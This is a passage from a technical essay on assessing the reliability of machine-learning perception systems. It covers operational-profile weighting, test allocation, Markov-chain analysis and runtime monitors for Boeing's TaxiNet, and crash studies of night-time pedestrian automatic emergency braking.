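The stated uncertainty is also very small. For the square, the estimate is 0.4891% and the upper bound at 97.5% confidence is 0.4899%. Zhao and colleagues get this bound by assuming that the errors in all the weights and failure rates are independent, so that they largely cancel over 62,500 cells. They concede that this assumption is hard to justify. The weights have to add up to 1, and neighbouring cells get their weights from the same data points. If all the errors went in the same direction, the margin could be up to 250 times (the square root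 of 62,500) as wide. The bound could then be as high as about 0.69%, which is still well below the test error.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the work, handles images differently. It selects images from the dataset at random, tests a small region around each, and weights each result by the estimated density of use at that image. As described, this procedure seems to count usage twice. If the dataset represents use, as Dong and colleagues assume, common kinds of image already appear more often in the sample, and the weights favour them again.

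Suppose a rare kind of image makes up 1% of use but takes up as much of the compressed space as the common kind. About 1% of the selected images would be rare, and each would have 1/99 the weight of a common one. The rare kind's share of the overall figure would then be about 0.01% instead of 1%. Under the paper's assumption, a plain average over the selected images would reflect use correctly.

### When use changes after testing

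Even a correct profile can go out of date. Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020), in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*, illustrate this with an invented online service whose requests fall into five groups. They estimate each group's failure rate from 4,000 requests and five failures in total, then apply three profiles to the same estimates.

| Group of requests | Estimated failure rate | First profile | Second profile | Third profile |
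|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.20% | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Overall failure rate | | 0.26% | 0.52% | 0.36% |

The failure rate is twice as high under the second profile, although the software is the same. The only difference between the profiles is that 30 percentage points of use have moved from group 3 to group 1. This raises the overall rate by the amount moved times the difference between the two groups' failure rates, 0.30 × (0.99% − 0.13%), or 0.26 percentage points.

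This rule may help explain why earlier studies disagree about how much an accurate profile matters. According to Pietrantuono and colleagues, Musa found that in 99.4% of the configurations he studied, the error in the reliability estimate was less than a fifth of the error in the profile. Pasquini and colleagues also found little effect, while Chen and colleagues found that the estimate's error grew in proportion to the profile's. Wrong weights barely change the estimate if a program fails about equally often in all its functions, but they can change it a lot for a camera network that is much worse in fog. Weyns and Runeson (2007), in *Sensitivity of Software System Reliability to Usage Profile Changes*, calculate such effects for software modelled as a Markov chain, where the profile determines the probabilities of moving between states.

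Pietrantuono and colleagues treat the weights as uncertain and update them as requests arrive. They use a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to several shares that add up to 1 and whose parameters are essentially counts. After 4,000 requests, 300 of them in group 1, that group's expected weight is 7.5% with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. Its failure rate is much less certain, at 0.99% with a standard deviation of 0.57 points. The uncertainty about group 1's failure rate affects the overall figure about ten times as much as the uncertainty about its weight.

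CUBICS, the method from the fog experiment, represents its weights in a similar way. Herd and colleagues usually start with the equivalent of one observation for each possible value. With seven kinds of weather and 1,000 observations, none of them in fog, the expected share of fog would be 1/1,007, or about 0.1%. But if all the observations come from one summer, the calculation does not reflect how winter will differ.

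When use may change, Pietrantuono and colleagues run several models, some using a long history of requests and others only recent ones, and choose whichever best predicts the latest mix. They tried this on five real web services for processing text. After 500 tests with equal weights, they changed the profile twice. When the second change was smaller, the estimated failure probability was off by an average of 4.8 percentage points if they kept the test result, 2.9 if they updated it with the full history, and 0.5 if the method chose the history. When it was larger, the errors were 8.4, 5.4 and 1.9 points.

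The updated estimates improve on the test result partly because they also use 5,000 requests from simulated operation. With failure rates of around 15%, an estimate from 500 tests would miss the true rate by more than one percentage point on average, even if the profile were right. The comparison between the two updating methods is fairer because both were given the same requests. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

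The method assumes that a change of profile affects only the weights and not the mix within each group. The recalculated braking figures for other fleets depend on the same assumption.

### Weights known only within limits

Engineers may have too little data to give a distribution over the weights but still be able to give a minimum and maximum for each one. To find the lowest overall correctness these limits allow, they give every condition its minimum weight, then add the remaining weight to the worst condition until it reaches its maximum, then to the next worst, and so on. Adding the remaining weight to the best conditions first gives the highest overall correctness.

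Take a distance estimator with three conditions.

| Condition | Correctness | Best estimate of weight | Limits for weight | Weight in the lowest case | Weight in the highest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 99.9% | 80% | 70–90% | 70% | 89.5% |
| Rain | 98% | 19% | 10–25% | 25% | 10% |
| Snow | 50% | 1% | 0.5–5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Overall correctness | | 99.0% | | 96.9% | 99.5% |

The overall figure could therefore be between 96.9% and 99.5%. Almost all of the drop from the best estimate to the lowest value comes from the four extra percentage points of snow, even though the limits for dry weather and rain are much wider. An engineer with time to investigate only one weight should therefore choose the weight for snow.

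If the requirement is 98%, the estimator meets it with the best estimate of the weights but not in the lowest case. The maker could improve the network's performance in snow, but weather records might be enough. If they show that snow makes up at most 2.8% of driving, the lowest value rises to just over 98%.

If nothing is known about the weights, all of the use could be in snow, so the overall figure could be as low as 50%. An overall figure that must hold for every possible user therefore can't be higher than the figure for the worst condition. If one condition has no tests, its lower bound is 0%, and so is any lower bound that must hold for all profiles.

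In 2017, Bishop and Povyakalo published a conservative bound for systems whose test and operational profiles differ. Pietrantuono and colleagues object to conservative methods because they typically require longer and more expensive testing to show that a system meets its target. In the three-condition example, a conservative method would require the maker to prepare for five times as much snow as it expects. But if the Dirichlet distribution comes from last year's traffic and use then changes, its average can be wrong with no sign of trouble.

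In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use data from one environment to set limits on the probabilities of a vision system's errors, and calculate the lowest probability of a safe run that these limits allow. They then use data from a new environment to estimate how likely it is that the true error probabilities there lie within the limits.

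They apply this to perception errors, but a fleet operator could do the same with weights. If 12 of a new fleet's first 400 trips are in snow, and every share was equally plausible beforehand, there is about a 96.5% probability that the true share of trips in snow is at most 5%. This holds only if the 400 trips are a fair sample of the whole year.

### Where to spend the tests

The weights also influence which tests engineers run. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) criticise methods that search for inputs a network gets wrong without considering how often those inputs occur. Such methods may use the testing budget on faults that users will hardly ever meet. This is a good argument if the aim is to reduce the total number of failures, but choosing tests by how often inputs occur leaves very few tests for rare conditions.

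The formula for estimating an overall figure as precisely as possible is known as Neyman allocation. Each condition gets tests in proportion to

weight × √(p × (1 − p)),

where p is its correctness. A condition gets more tests if it is common or if its results vary a lot.

Suppose ordinary weather makes up 99% of use and has a failure rate of 1%, while snow makes up 1% and has a failure rate of 10%. With 1,000 tests, Neyman allocation assigns 970 to ordinary weather and 30 to snow. The next table compares this split with other ways to divide the tests. A standard error is the typical size of the error that chance produces in an estimate.

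| Tests in ordinary weather | Tests in snow | Standard error, overall figure | Standard error, figure for snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 (by share of use) | 10 | 0.33 points | 9.5 points |
| 970 (Neyman) | 30 | 0.32 points | 5.5 points |
| 800 | 200 | 0.35 points | 2.1 points |
| 500 (equal) | 500 | 0.44 points | 1.3 points |

Thirty tests are far too few for a strong guarantee for snow. Even if all of them succeeded, the lower bound on the success rate at 95% confidence would be only 90.5%. A guarantee of 99% would need 299 tests without a failure in each condition. Only the equal split, not the Neyman split, allows that many.

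The conflict is fairly mild here because the overall figure loses little precision when the allocation moves away from the optimum. Giving snow 200 tests instead of 30 raises the overall standard error by less than a tenth and cuts the standard error for snow by more than half. The engineers would need about 1,890 tests with an equal split to match the overall precision of the Neyman split. The conflict becomes severe when there are dozens of rare conditions, as in the drone example.

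Neyman allocation also depends on failure rates that the engineers don't know before testing. Estimates from a small trial can easily be wrong for a rare condition. At a failure rate of 10%, there is a 35% chance that ten trial runs in snow will all succeed. The estimated variation is then zero, and the formula assigns no further tests to snow. A minimum number of tests for every condition prevents this. *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* (Williams, 2014), course material on Musa's methods, recommends distributing tests by criticality as well as use, so a rare but dangerous function can get more tests than its frequency alone would justify.

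### Total losses and one driver's risk

Whether the average or the figure for each condition matters more depends on who is using them. In the same example, a million runs would produce about 9,900 failures in ordinary weather and 1,000 in snow. Halving the failure rate in ordinary weather would prevent 4,950 failures, and halving it in snow would prevent 500. If all failures cost the same and both improvements are equally expensive, an insurer covering the whole fleet should prefer the first, because it would reduce expected losses by almost ten times as much.

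The failure rate in snow is the figure that matters for a driver who spends the winter in the mountains. That driver would get almost nothing from that improvement, because the system would still fail in one of every ten runs in snow.

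## Camera-guided taxiing: checking the declared domain during operation

A driver who spends the winter in the mountains would be safer in a car that detects snow and stops relying on its distance estimator. The car would need a domain monitor, which checks during operation whether the system is inside the declared domain. Unlike the simulator in the braking tests, the monitor would have to infer the conditions from sensor data and could get them wrong.

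TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways, is a good case for studying such checks. It estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading angle from a camera image of 360 × 200 pixels, and a controller uses these estimates to steer the plane back towards the line. The system fails if the plane gets more than 8 m from the line or turns more than 35° away from it.

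### From a confusion matrix to a failure probability

The network's error rate doesn't directly give the probability that the plane leaves the taxiway. The controller can often correct for one bad estimate at the next image, but it may not recover from several in a row. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates the failure probability by replacing the camera and the network with a table of probabilities.

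They divide the distance into five classes and the heading into three, and compare TaxiNet's estimates with the true values for 11,108 images. The result is a confusion matrix, which for the heading looks like this:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (within about 12°) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
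| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The percentages become part of a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. At each step, the model draws an estimate from the row for the plane's true state, the controller chooses an action, and the plane moves. PRISM, a program that analyses such chains, calculates the probability of reaching a failure within a given number of steps. The model's size depends on the number of classes, not the size of the network, so the calculation takes less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

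To see how errors combine, suppose a simplified controller reacts only to the estimated heading and turns the plane by one class per step. If the plane is heading straight, the network has a 30.4% chance of reporting "left", which makes the controller turn the plane right. The network then has a 10.7% chance of reporting "left" again, which makes the controller turn the plane further right, past the 35° limit. The probability of both errors is 0.304 × 0.107, or 3.3%. The corresponding failure to the left has a probability of 0.021 × 0, or zero. The network's overall heading accuracy of 70% does not show this difference.

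The zero comes from 2,101 images of a plane heading left, none of which the network classified as heading right. The true error rate could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate confidence intervals for the failure probabilities, but leave out transitions that never occurred in the data. The intervals therefore don't account for rare errors that the network happened not to make on these images.

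The model also assumes that the mix of images stays the same over time and that, given the plane's state, each estimate is independent of the others. With a real camera, a skid mark or a low sun could cause wrong estimates for many images in a row. Păsăreanu and colleagues call their method an average-case analysis.

### A guard that rejects images

TaxiNet's run-time guard checks whether the controller may use an estimate. It looks for patterns in the network's internal values that tend to accompany errors of more than 1 m or 5°. One of its rules combines eight conditions on individual neurons' values. If an image matches one of these rules, the system discards it and takes another. After M rejections in a row, the system stops operating and hands over to a fail-safe mechanism, such as the pilot.

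Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) pass. Păsăreanu and colleagues build a new confusion matrix from these images alone and put it into the Markov chain. They plot the resulting failure probabilities without printing the values, but the appendix to the extended version, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), contains the full model. A recalculation from that model, for a plane that starts on the centre line, heads straight and makes three moves, gives these values:

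| Failure | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| More than 8 m from the centre line | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Turned more than 35° | 1.71% | 0.76% |

The guard prevents more than half of the failures of each kind, but the remaining risk is high for an aircraft. Even with the guard, a plane that taxied along 20 such stretches, starting each one centred and straight, would have about an 8% chance of leaving the taxiway. The system was at an early stage, and the industrial partner cared more about the trends than about the exact probabilities.

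The guard accepts or rejects each image based on the network's internal values, not on whether the plane is in the declared domain, so it can reject an image taken in perfect weather and accept one taken in fog. It also probably accepts many estimates that are bad by its own standard, because the network's heading error averages 7.9° over all images, well above the 5° limit.

Păsăreanu and colleagues find that the system very rarely has to stop. In their model, each new image has a 17.9% chance of being rejected, regardless of whether the previous one was. With M = 3, the probability of three rejections in a row is 0.179³, or about 0.6% per step. But if the guard rejects an image because the taxiway is dark, it will probably reject the next one too. In the extreme case, every retry would give the same result and the system would stop at 17.9% of steps for any value of M.

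### Bright and dark, one after the other

The network's accuracy depends heavily on light. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divide the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network classifies the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. The overall accuracy of 70% describes neither group well, and implies that about 43% of the images are bright. When the plane is centred and heading straight, the network classifies 964 bright images correctly and misclassifies 44 as heading left. For dark images, the corresponding counts are 499 and 621.

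Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate Markov chain for each lighting condition and join the chains in the order the conditions occur. For each possible starting position, they calculate the probability that the plane fails during 20 steps in that light and the probability that it ends at each position. Those end positions are the starting positions for the next 20 steps.

Take a simplified plane that is either centred or off-centre. Suppose that 20 dark steps from a centred start end in failure with a probability of 20%, off-centre with 20% and centred with 60%. In bright light, the plane fails with a probability of 1% if it starts centred and 10% if it starts off-centre. The failure probability for darkness followed by light is then

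0.20 + 0.60 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.226,

or 22.6%. The second half is riskier than a bright stretch usually is, because darkness has pushed some planes off the line.

The next table gives the failure probabilities that Watson and colleagues calculate over 40 steps. In each column, the plane starts in the stated position with a probability of at least 90%, and each figure is the worst case under that condition. In the pooled row, the model chooses bright or dark light at random at every step, in proportion to the number of bright and dark images in the dataset.

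| Light | Start centred and straight | Start within 4.8 m of the line | Start far to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| Pooled | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

For a plane that starts centred and straight, the pooled figure is ten times the 3.0% failure probability in constant bright light and little more than half the 55.1% in constant darkness. It is a reasonable average, since weighting those two probabilities by the shares of bright and dark images gives about 33%. But it assumes light that flickers between day and night, which no plane encounters while taxiing, and an operator who taxis only by day would greatly overestimate the risk by relying on it.

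The order of the conditions also matters. Forty steps that are half bright and half dark have the same usage profile in either order. But for a start within 4.8 m of the line, the worst-case failure probability is 37.1% if the bright half comes first and 57.0% if the dark half does. A bright first half probably gives the controller a chance to straighten the plane before the estimates get worse. A weighted average of one figure per condition can't represent this, because the figure for each condition depends on what came before.

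The effect is larger in the paper's second example, a simulated model car that uses laser measurements to steer around a track. The conditions are left turns, right turns and straights, and the car has at least a 90% probability of starting centred and facing forward. The worst-case failure probability is 33.8% for four left turns in a row and 51.4% for a right turn, two straights and a left turn. Replacing that final left turn with a right turn lowers the figure to 6.0%. The left turn must therefore add at least 45 percentage points, more than the total for four left turns from the start, so how the car enters a turn evidently matters more than the number of turns.

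When nobody knows the order in advance, Watson and colleagues use a more cautious rule. They look for a condition on the plane's possible positions that limits the failure probability to ε in every kind of light, and that is true again at the end for the planes that have not failed. After k stretches in any order, the failure probability is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

For bright light alone, Watson and colleagues can use ε = 0.01, which gives an upper bound of 9.6% after ten stretches. If each stretch may be bright or dark, they use ε = 0.306, and the bound is 51.8% after two stretches and 83.9% after five. They warn that the probabilities come from highly simplified models, so the exact values deserve little trust.

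The calculation for TaxiNet doesn't require the plane to detect the light level, since the controller behaves the same way in bright and dark conditions. The analysis of the model car, by contrast, assumes a perfect detector that always gives the controller the correct type of track segment. An aircraft operator who declared bright light as TaxiNet's domain would also need a detector, and a real one would take time to react. After a bright stretch, a centred plane has about a 30% chance of failure over 20 dark steps. If that risk were spread evenly over the steps, a detector that took three steps to register the darkness would still leave the plane with about a 5% risk of failure.

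### Learning a monitor from simulations

A light sensor and a threshold might be enough to detect bright light. Other domains are harder to recognise because they depend on things that no single sensor measures. For these, engineers can train a monitor on many simulated runs. They give it only what the system could observe in operation, such as its recent estimates, speed and light sensor readings, and leave out data available only in the simulator, such as the exact density of the fog. For each moment, they note whether the system broke its safety requirement shortly afterwards, and they train a classifier, such as a decision tree, to predict this from the recent observations.

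The first classifier will usually miss some dangers, so the engineers search the simulator for runs in which it permitted operation and the system then failed, add those runs to the training data, and retrain it. They also have to count the runs in which it blocked operation needlessly, since a monitor that always blocks operation would never miss a danger. The best monitor permits the most operation while keeping missed dangers below a chosen limit.

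Such a monitor learns the domain from the system's behaviour instead of from a written declaration. It may show that light rain is harmless at low speed, which would make the usable domain larger than the declared one. But the learned boundary may be hard to state in words, and it changes when engineers retrain the perception network. A written domain such as "dry weather" stays the same after retraining, and a supplier can give a guarantee for it.

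The learned boundary can only be as good as the observations. If two scenes produce the same observations but the system fails in only one, no classifier can tell them apart. Halin and colleagues found an example of this in their work on weather models, where nearly identical images had very different weather settings.

To measure how often the monitor misses a danger, engineers need runs that weren't used to train it. As in the drone example, 299 dangerous runs without a miss would show, at 95% confidence, that the monitor misses at most 1% of dangers, averaged over the simulator's mix.

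### Checking the estimates instead of the conditions

A third kind of monitor checks only whether the estimates could lead the plane into danger, without checking the weather, the light or the network's internal values. In her slides *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu first removes the network from the model, so that the estimates can be wrong in any way. An algorithm then finds the weakest assumption about the estimates that keeps the plane safe, meaning the one that rules out only the sequences of estimates that could lead to a failure.

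Some errors are harmless. Suppose the plane is more than 2.7 m to the right of the line and heading right by more than about 12°. The estimates in the slides have three classes each for position and heading, which gives nine combinations. The controller still reacts safely if the network gets both right, gets the position right but reports a straight heading, or gets the heading right but places the plane near the centre. The other six combinations can lead to a failure. For continuous movement, a Lyapunov function serves a similar purpose. It measures how far the plane is from its goal, and an estimate is acceptable if the resulting command still makes that measure shrink.

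In operation the true position is unknown, so the monitor uses a version of the assumption that refers only to the estimates. The estimates determine the commands, and the commands determine where the plane goes, so the monitor can in effect work out the plane's position without assuming the estimates are accurate. This requires a known starting position and a correct model of the plane's movement. The monitor blocks the system when the next estimate would make a failure possible.

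This gives a guarantee without percentages, and it holds in fog, at night and for images unlike any in the dataset. It depends instead on the model of the plane's movement, so a patch of ice that makes the wheels slip could invalidate it. The drawback, according to the slides, is that the monitor keeps the plane safe by preventing it from operating. With a poor network, the monitor could stop the plane so often that the system would be of little use.

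### What an imperfect monitor achieves

A domain monitor makes two kinds of mistake. It rejects some in-domain inputs, which costs availability, and accepts some out-of-domain ones, which lets in failures. Suppose that 90% of inputs are in-domain and the component is correct on 99.9% of them, while it is correct on 90% of the rest. The monitor accepts 98% of the in-domain inputs and 5% of the out-of-domain ones. For 10,000 inputs, the expected numbers are:

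| | All inputs | Failures without a monitor | Accepted inputs | Failures among accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 9,000 | 9 | 8,820 | 8.8 |
| Out-of-domain | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 109 | 8,870 | 13.8 |

Without a monitor, the system is correct on 98.91% of inputs. With the monitor, it runs 88.7% of the time and is correct on about 99.84% of accepted inputs (1 − 13.8/8,870). The monitor removes seven in eight failures. It wrongly accepts 50 out-of-domain inputs, which are only 0.6% of the accepted inputs but cause 36% of the remaining failures.

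The 99.84% means little without the 88.7%, because a manufacturer could raise the first figure by making the monitor accept only the easiest inputs. Similarly, a smaller declared domain makes an if-then guarantee easier to meet.

Both figures also depend on the usage profile. If only half of a fleet's inputs were in-domain, the same component and monitor would be correct on about 99.42% of accepted inputs, and the system would run 51.5% of the time. The failure rate among accepted inputs would be almost four times as high as before, because more of them would be out-of-domain. The operator would notice the frequent rejections long before the higher failure rate.

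### When the monitor and the component fail together

The calculation assumes that the component fails on 10% of out-of-domain inputs whether or not the monitor accepts them. This may be wrong in fog. If the monitor uses the same camera as the distance estimator, a grey, featureless image may cause the monitor to miss the fog and the estimator to miss the car ahead.

In the worst case, the component fails on all 50 out-of-domain inputs that the monitor accepts. The 8,870 accepted inputs then include 58.8 failures, and correctness falls from 99.84% to 99.34%. Testing the monitor and the component separately would give the same results as before, because the monitor still accepts 98% of in-domain and 5% of out-of-domain inputs, and the component is still correct on 90% of out-of-domain inputs.

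The monitor's errors can also fall on inputs that the estimator still handles correctly. Thick fog is easier to recognise than thin fog and probably worse for the estimator. If the monitor rejects all the thick fog, and the only fog it accepts is thin enough for the estimator to handle, the correctness among accepted inputs rises to about 99.90%.

To find out which case applies, engineers have to test the monitor and the component on the same inputs and count how often the monitor accepts an input on which the component is wrong. In the example, this happens for 0.5% of out-of-domain inputs if the two kinds of error are independent, and for 5% in the worst case. If it never happened in a test of about 600 out-of-domain inputs, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.5%.

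Checking the declared conditions with a different sensor makes it less likely that the network and the check will fail together. The airport's visibility measurements and a separate light sensor don't depend on the plane's camera. TaxiNet's guard uses values from inside the network it is supposed to check, so any flaw in the camera image reaches both. For the braking system, the width of a vehicle ahead is harder to check independently, because the car would probably have to estimate it from the same camera image as the distance.

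In CUBICS, mislabelled images only distort a recall figure, but the same mistake in a monitor lets the component act outside its domain.

### After a rejection

The monitor in the example rejects 1,130 of 10,000 inputs, and the component would have been right on about 1,035 of them, or 91.6%. The monitor therefore discards about eleven correct results for every failure it avoids. It makes the whole system safer only if whatever takes over is right on more than 91.6% of the rejected inputs. If a pilot handles 99.99% of them correctly, the system is right on 99.86% of all inputs, compared with 99.30% if the replacement handles only 95% correctly.

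A plane on a taxiway can often reasonably stop, though it may block other aircraft, and stopping on a runway could be dangerous. A drone near a wall can't simply switch off its motors. A car in sudden fog has to keep braking and steering, and if it stops in its lane, the driver behind may not see it. The pilot or driver also needs time to take over, and until then the system has to continue with an estimate it has just rejected, or without any.

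Frequent false alarms make this worse. If the monitor rejects 2% of in-domain images independently of one another, it has an 87% chance of rejecting at least one of 100 images taken in perfect weather. A system that called the pilot each time would soon be switched off. Waiting for several rejections in a row, as TaxiNet's guard does, avoids most of these calls, but when the weather has changed, the plane spends longer outside its domain before anyone takes over.

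## Pedestrian braking at night: a benefit on average and a condition without one

The driver is driving the whole time with automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, so nobody has to take over when the system reaches its limits. If the system misses a person in the dark, the car usually does what it would have done without the system. Ordinary cars have had the feature for years, so researchers can use police crash records to see where it helps, without a simulator.

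### The same models with and without the system

The best-known early comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, Cicchino (2022) compared cars of the same model and year with and without pedestrian braking, using models from 2017 to 2020 on which it was optional. Police in 18 states recorded 1,483 pedestrian crashes involving these cars.

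Cars with the system had 24.0 pedestrian crashes per 100,000 insured vehicle years, 42% fewer than the 41.6 for cars without it. Part of that difference comes from the mix of models and drivers. After adjusting for the model, the driver's age and sex, the state, the year and the headlights, Cicchino estimated a reduction of 27% (95% confidence interval 14% to 38%).

Insurance records don't show whether a car drove by day or by night. To study the effect of light, Cicchino compared 646 of the pedestrian crashes with 32,050 crashes in which another vehicle hit one of the study cars from behind. Pedestrian braking should hardly affect how often a car is hit from behind, so these rear-end crashes indicate how much the cars drove in each light condition. If cars with the system have fewer pedestrian crashes per rear-end crash than cars without it, the system is presumably preventing some. The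 method would overstate the benefit if automatic braking often caused rear-end crashes.

| Light | Share of the 646 crashes | Estimated change with the system | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 100% | −25% | −41% to −5% |
| Daylight | 59% | −32% | −49% to −9% |
| Dawn, dusk, or dark with street lighting | 30% | −33% | −56% to +1% |
| Dark without street lighting | 11% | +32% | −25% to +133% |

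The full study, which contains these intervals, accompanies *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), in which IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), ask the US regulator to require pedestrian braking that works in all light conditions.

The result for lit streets at night may be too favourable. More than 70% of the crashed cars with pedestrian braking also had high beam assist, which switches the headlights between high and low beam, while most of those without pedestrian braking did not. Cicchino could not separate the effects of the two features, and better headlight use may have prevented some crashes.

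She also found no reduction on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. Excluding those crashes and the ones on unlit roads in the dark leaves 361 of the 646, or 56%, with an estimated reduction of 45%. A 45% reduction in 56% of crashes and none in the rest gives 25% overall, the same as the figure for all conditions.

The 56% resemble a declared domain, but Cicchino set its boundary after seeing where the system seemed to fail. Some of the apparent failures may have been due to chance, so the 45% is probably somewhat too high as a forecast for new crashes.

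### "None detected" on 71 crashes

About 71 of the crashes happened in the dark without street lighting. The interval for the system's effect on them runs from 25% fewer crashes to 133% more. A 25% reduction is also the estimated benefit over all conditions, so these crashes alone are consistent with the system working about as well on unlit roads as it does on average, but also with it more than doubling the number of crashes there.

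A study would need an interval about half as wide, on the logarithmic scale used for such estimates, to show a 25% reduction on unlit roads. That would require roughly four times as many crashes, or about 275, and the estimate would still have to come out at 25%.

The comparison between daylight and dark, unlit roads is more informative. If the system worked equally well in both, a difference as large as the observed one would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Cicchino made several such comparisons, by light, speed and turning, so chance is a somewhat more likely explanation than the 3% suggests. It is still reasonable to conclude that the systems of those years worked less well on dark, unlit roads, but the evidence that they had no effect there is much weaker.

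Cicchino found no evidence that pedestrian braking was effective in these conditions. The petition makes the stronger claim that it "does not reduce pedestrian crash risk in the dark without street lighting", but 71 crashes are too few to establish that.

### Newer crash studies

The cars in that study are now at least six years old. *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash* (Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall, 2025) made the same kind of comparison using Swedish crashes from 2012 to 2022 and cars from those model years. In darkness, cars with pedestrian braking hit 166 pedestrians, and other vehicles ran into them from behind 283 times, a ratio of 0.587. Cars without it hit 658 pedestrians, and other vehicles ran into them from behind 932 times, a ratio of 0.706. The ratio was therefore 16.9% lower for cars with pedestrian braking.

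The margin of error is 17.9 percentage points, so the result doesn't quite rule out zero effect. In daylight the reduction was 20.3%, with a margin of 12.0 points. The two estimates are less than four points apart, so the difference in statistical significance doesn't show that the system works by day and not by night. The Swedish result doesn't contradict the American one, because the "darkness" category combines lit streets with unlit roads, and Cicchino also found a benefit on lit streets.

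Amin and colleagues estimate a reduction of 34.0% in rain, fog or snow, and 17.3% in good visibility. The larger reduction in bad weather is surprising, given the camera network's poor recall in fog. But the margins, 20.6 and 11.6 points, are wide enough for chance to explain the difference, and many cars also use radar, which works better in bad weather than a camera does.

The average itself is in doubt. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government, linked data on 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) puts the crash reduction from pedestrian braking at 8.5%, about a third of Cicchino's estimate. For fatal or serious crashes the estimate is 10.0%, but it isn't statistically significant. PARTS also counts cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, whom a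 system built for pedestrians may detect less reliably, and includes cars from 2015 and 2016. It is unclear how much of the gap these differences explain.

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026) looks at individual conditions, but it measures whether cars with a feature make up an unusually large share of the cars in a particular kind of crash. Cars with pedestrian braking are overrepresented in collisions with people aged 15 to 19. This suggests that the system prevents fewer collisions with teenagers than with others, but the data record only which cars had the system, not whether it was switched on or what it did.

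### Night tests and reflective clothing

Track tests can isolate the effect of darkness, which crash records can't. In early 2022, IIHS ran eight small SUVs through its daytime pedestrian test on a dark track. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reports that most did worse than in daylight, especially with low beams. The Volkswagen Taos, the only car that relied on radar alone, did about as well in the dark as in daylight, so a buyer who looked only for consistency across conditions would have chosen the car with the worst daytime result of the eight.

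When IIHS introduced official night ratings in August 2022, only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and more than half received the lowest rating or no credit (IIHS, *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, 2022).

In later night-time tests by AAA (2025), the American motoring association, cars avoided the pedestrian dummy 60% of the time, up from 0% in 2019. The cars drove at 25 mph towards a robotic adult dummy crossing a closed course (Carrier Management, 2025). But more than 60% of US pedestrian deaths in 2019 occurred where the speed limit was 40 mph or higher, according to figures in Cicchino's study.

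AAA also dressed the dummy in the high-visibility clothing that roadside workers wear. The clothing did no harm in daylight, and the cars avoided 95% of collisions. At night, its effects ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

IIHS had already found a similar problem in tests of three 2023 models, which Automotive Dive names as the Honda CR-V, the Mazda CX-5 and the Subaru Forester. The cars approached a crossing dummy at 25 mph with no roadway lighting, or with the crosswalk lit to 10 lux or the federally recommended 20 lux. Safety+Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi-vis clothing, IIHS says* reports that two of the three hit the dummy in most runs. In IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), IIHS president David Harkey calls it untenable that clothes people wear for safety may make them harder for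 cars to recognise.

Without these tests, an engineer choosing conditions from driving experience would include dark clothing at night but probably leave out reflective strips, since they make a person easier for a driver to see. Even a separate figure for "pedestrians in the dark" can therefore average over people the car nearly always detects and a roadside worker in reflective strips whom it misses.

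### Counting crashes or deaths

Using a usage profile based on distance driven to average percentage reductions in crashes makes little sense, because a mile on an unlit road at night is more dangerous to pedestrians than a mile in daylight. To calculate how many crashes the system prevents, one has to weight each condition by its share of crashes, or by its share of deaths to calculate lives saved.

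According to the IIHS and HLDI petition, which uses the federal database of fatal crashes, 36% of fatal pedestrian crashes in 2020 happened in the dark without street lighting. The same conditions accounted for only 14% of pedestrian crashes of all severities. More than three quarters of pedestrian deaths in 2019 happened in the dark, but many were on lit streets, where Cicchino's estimate shows a benefit.

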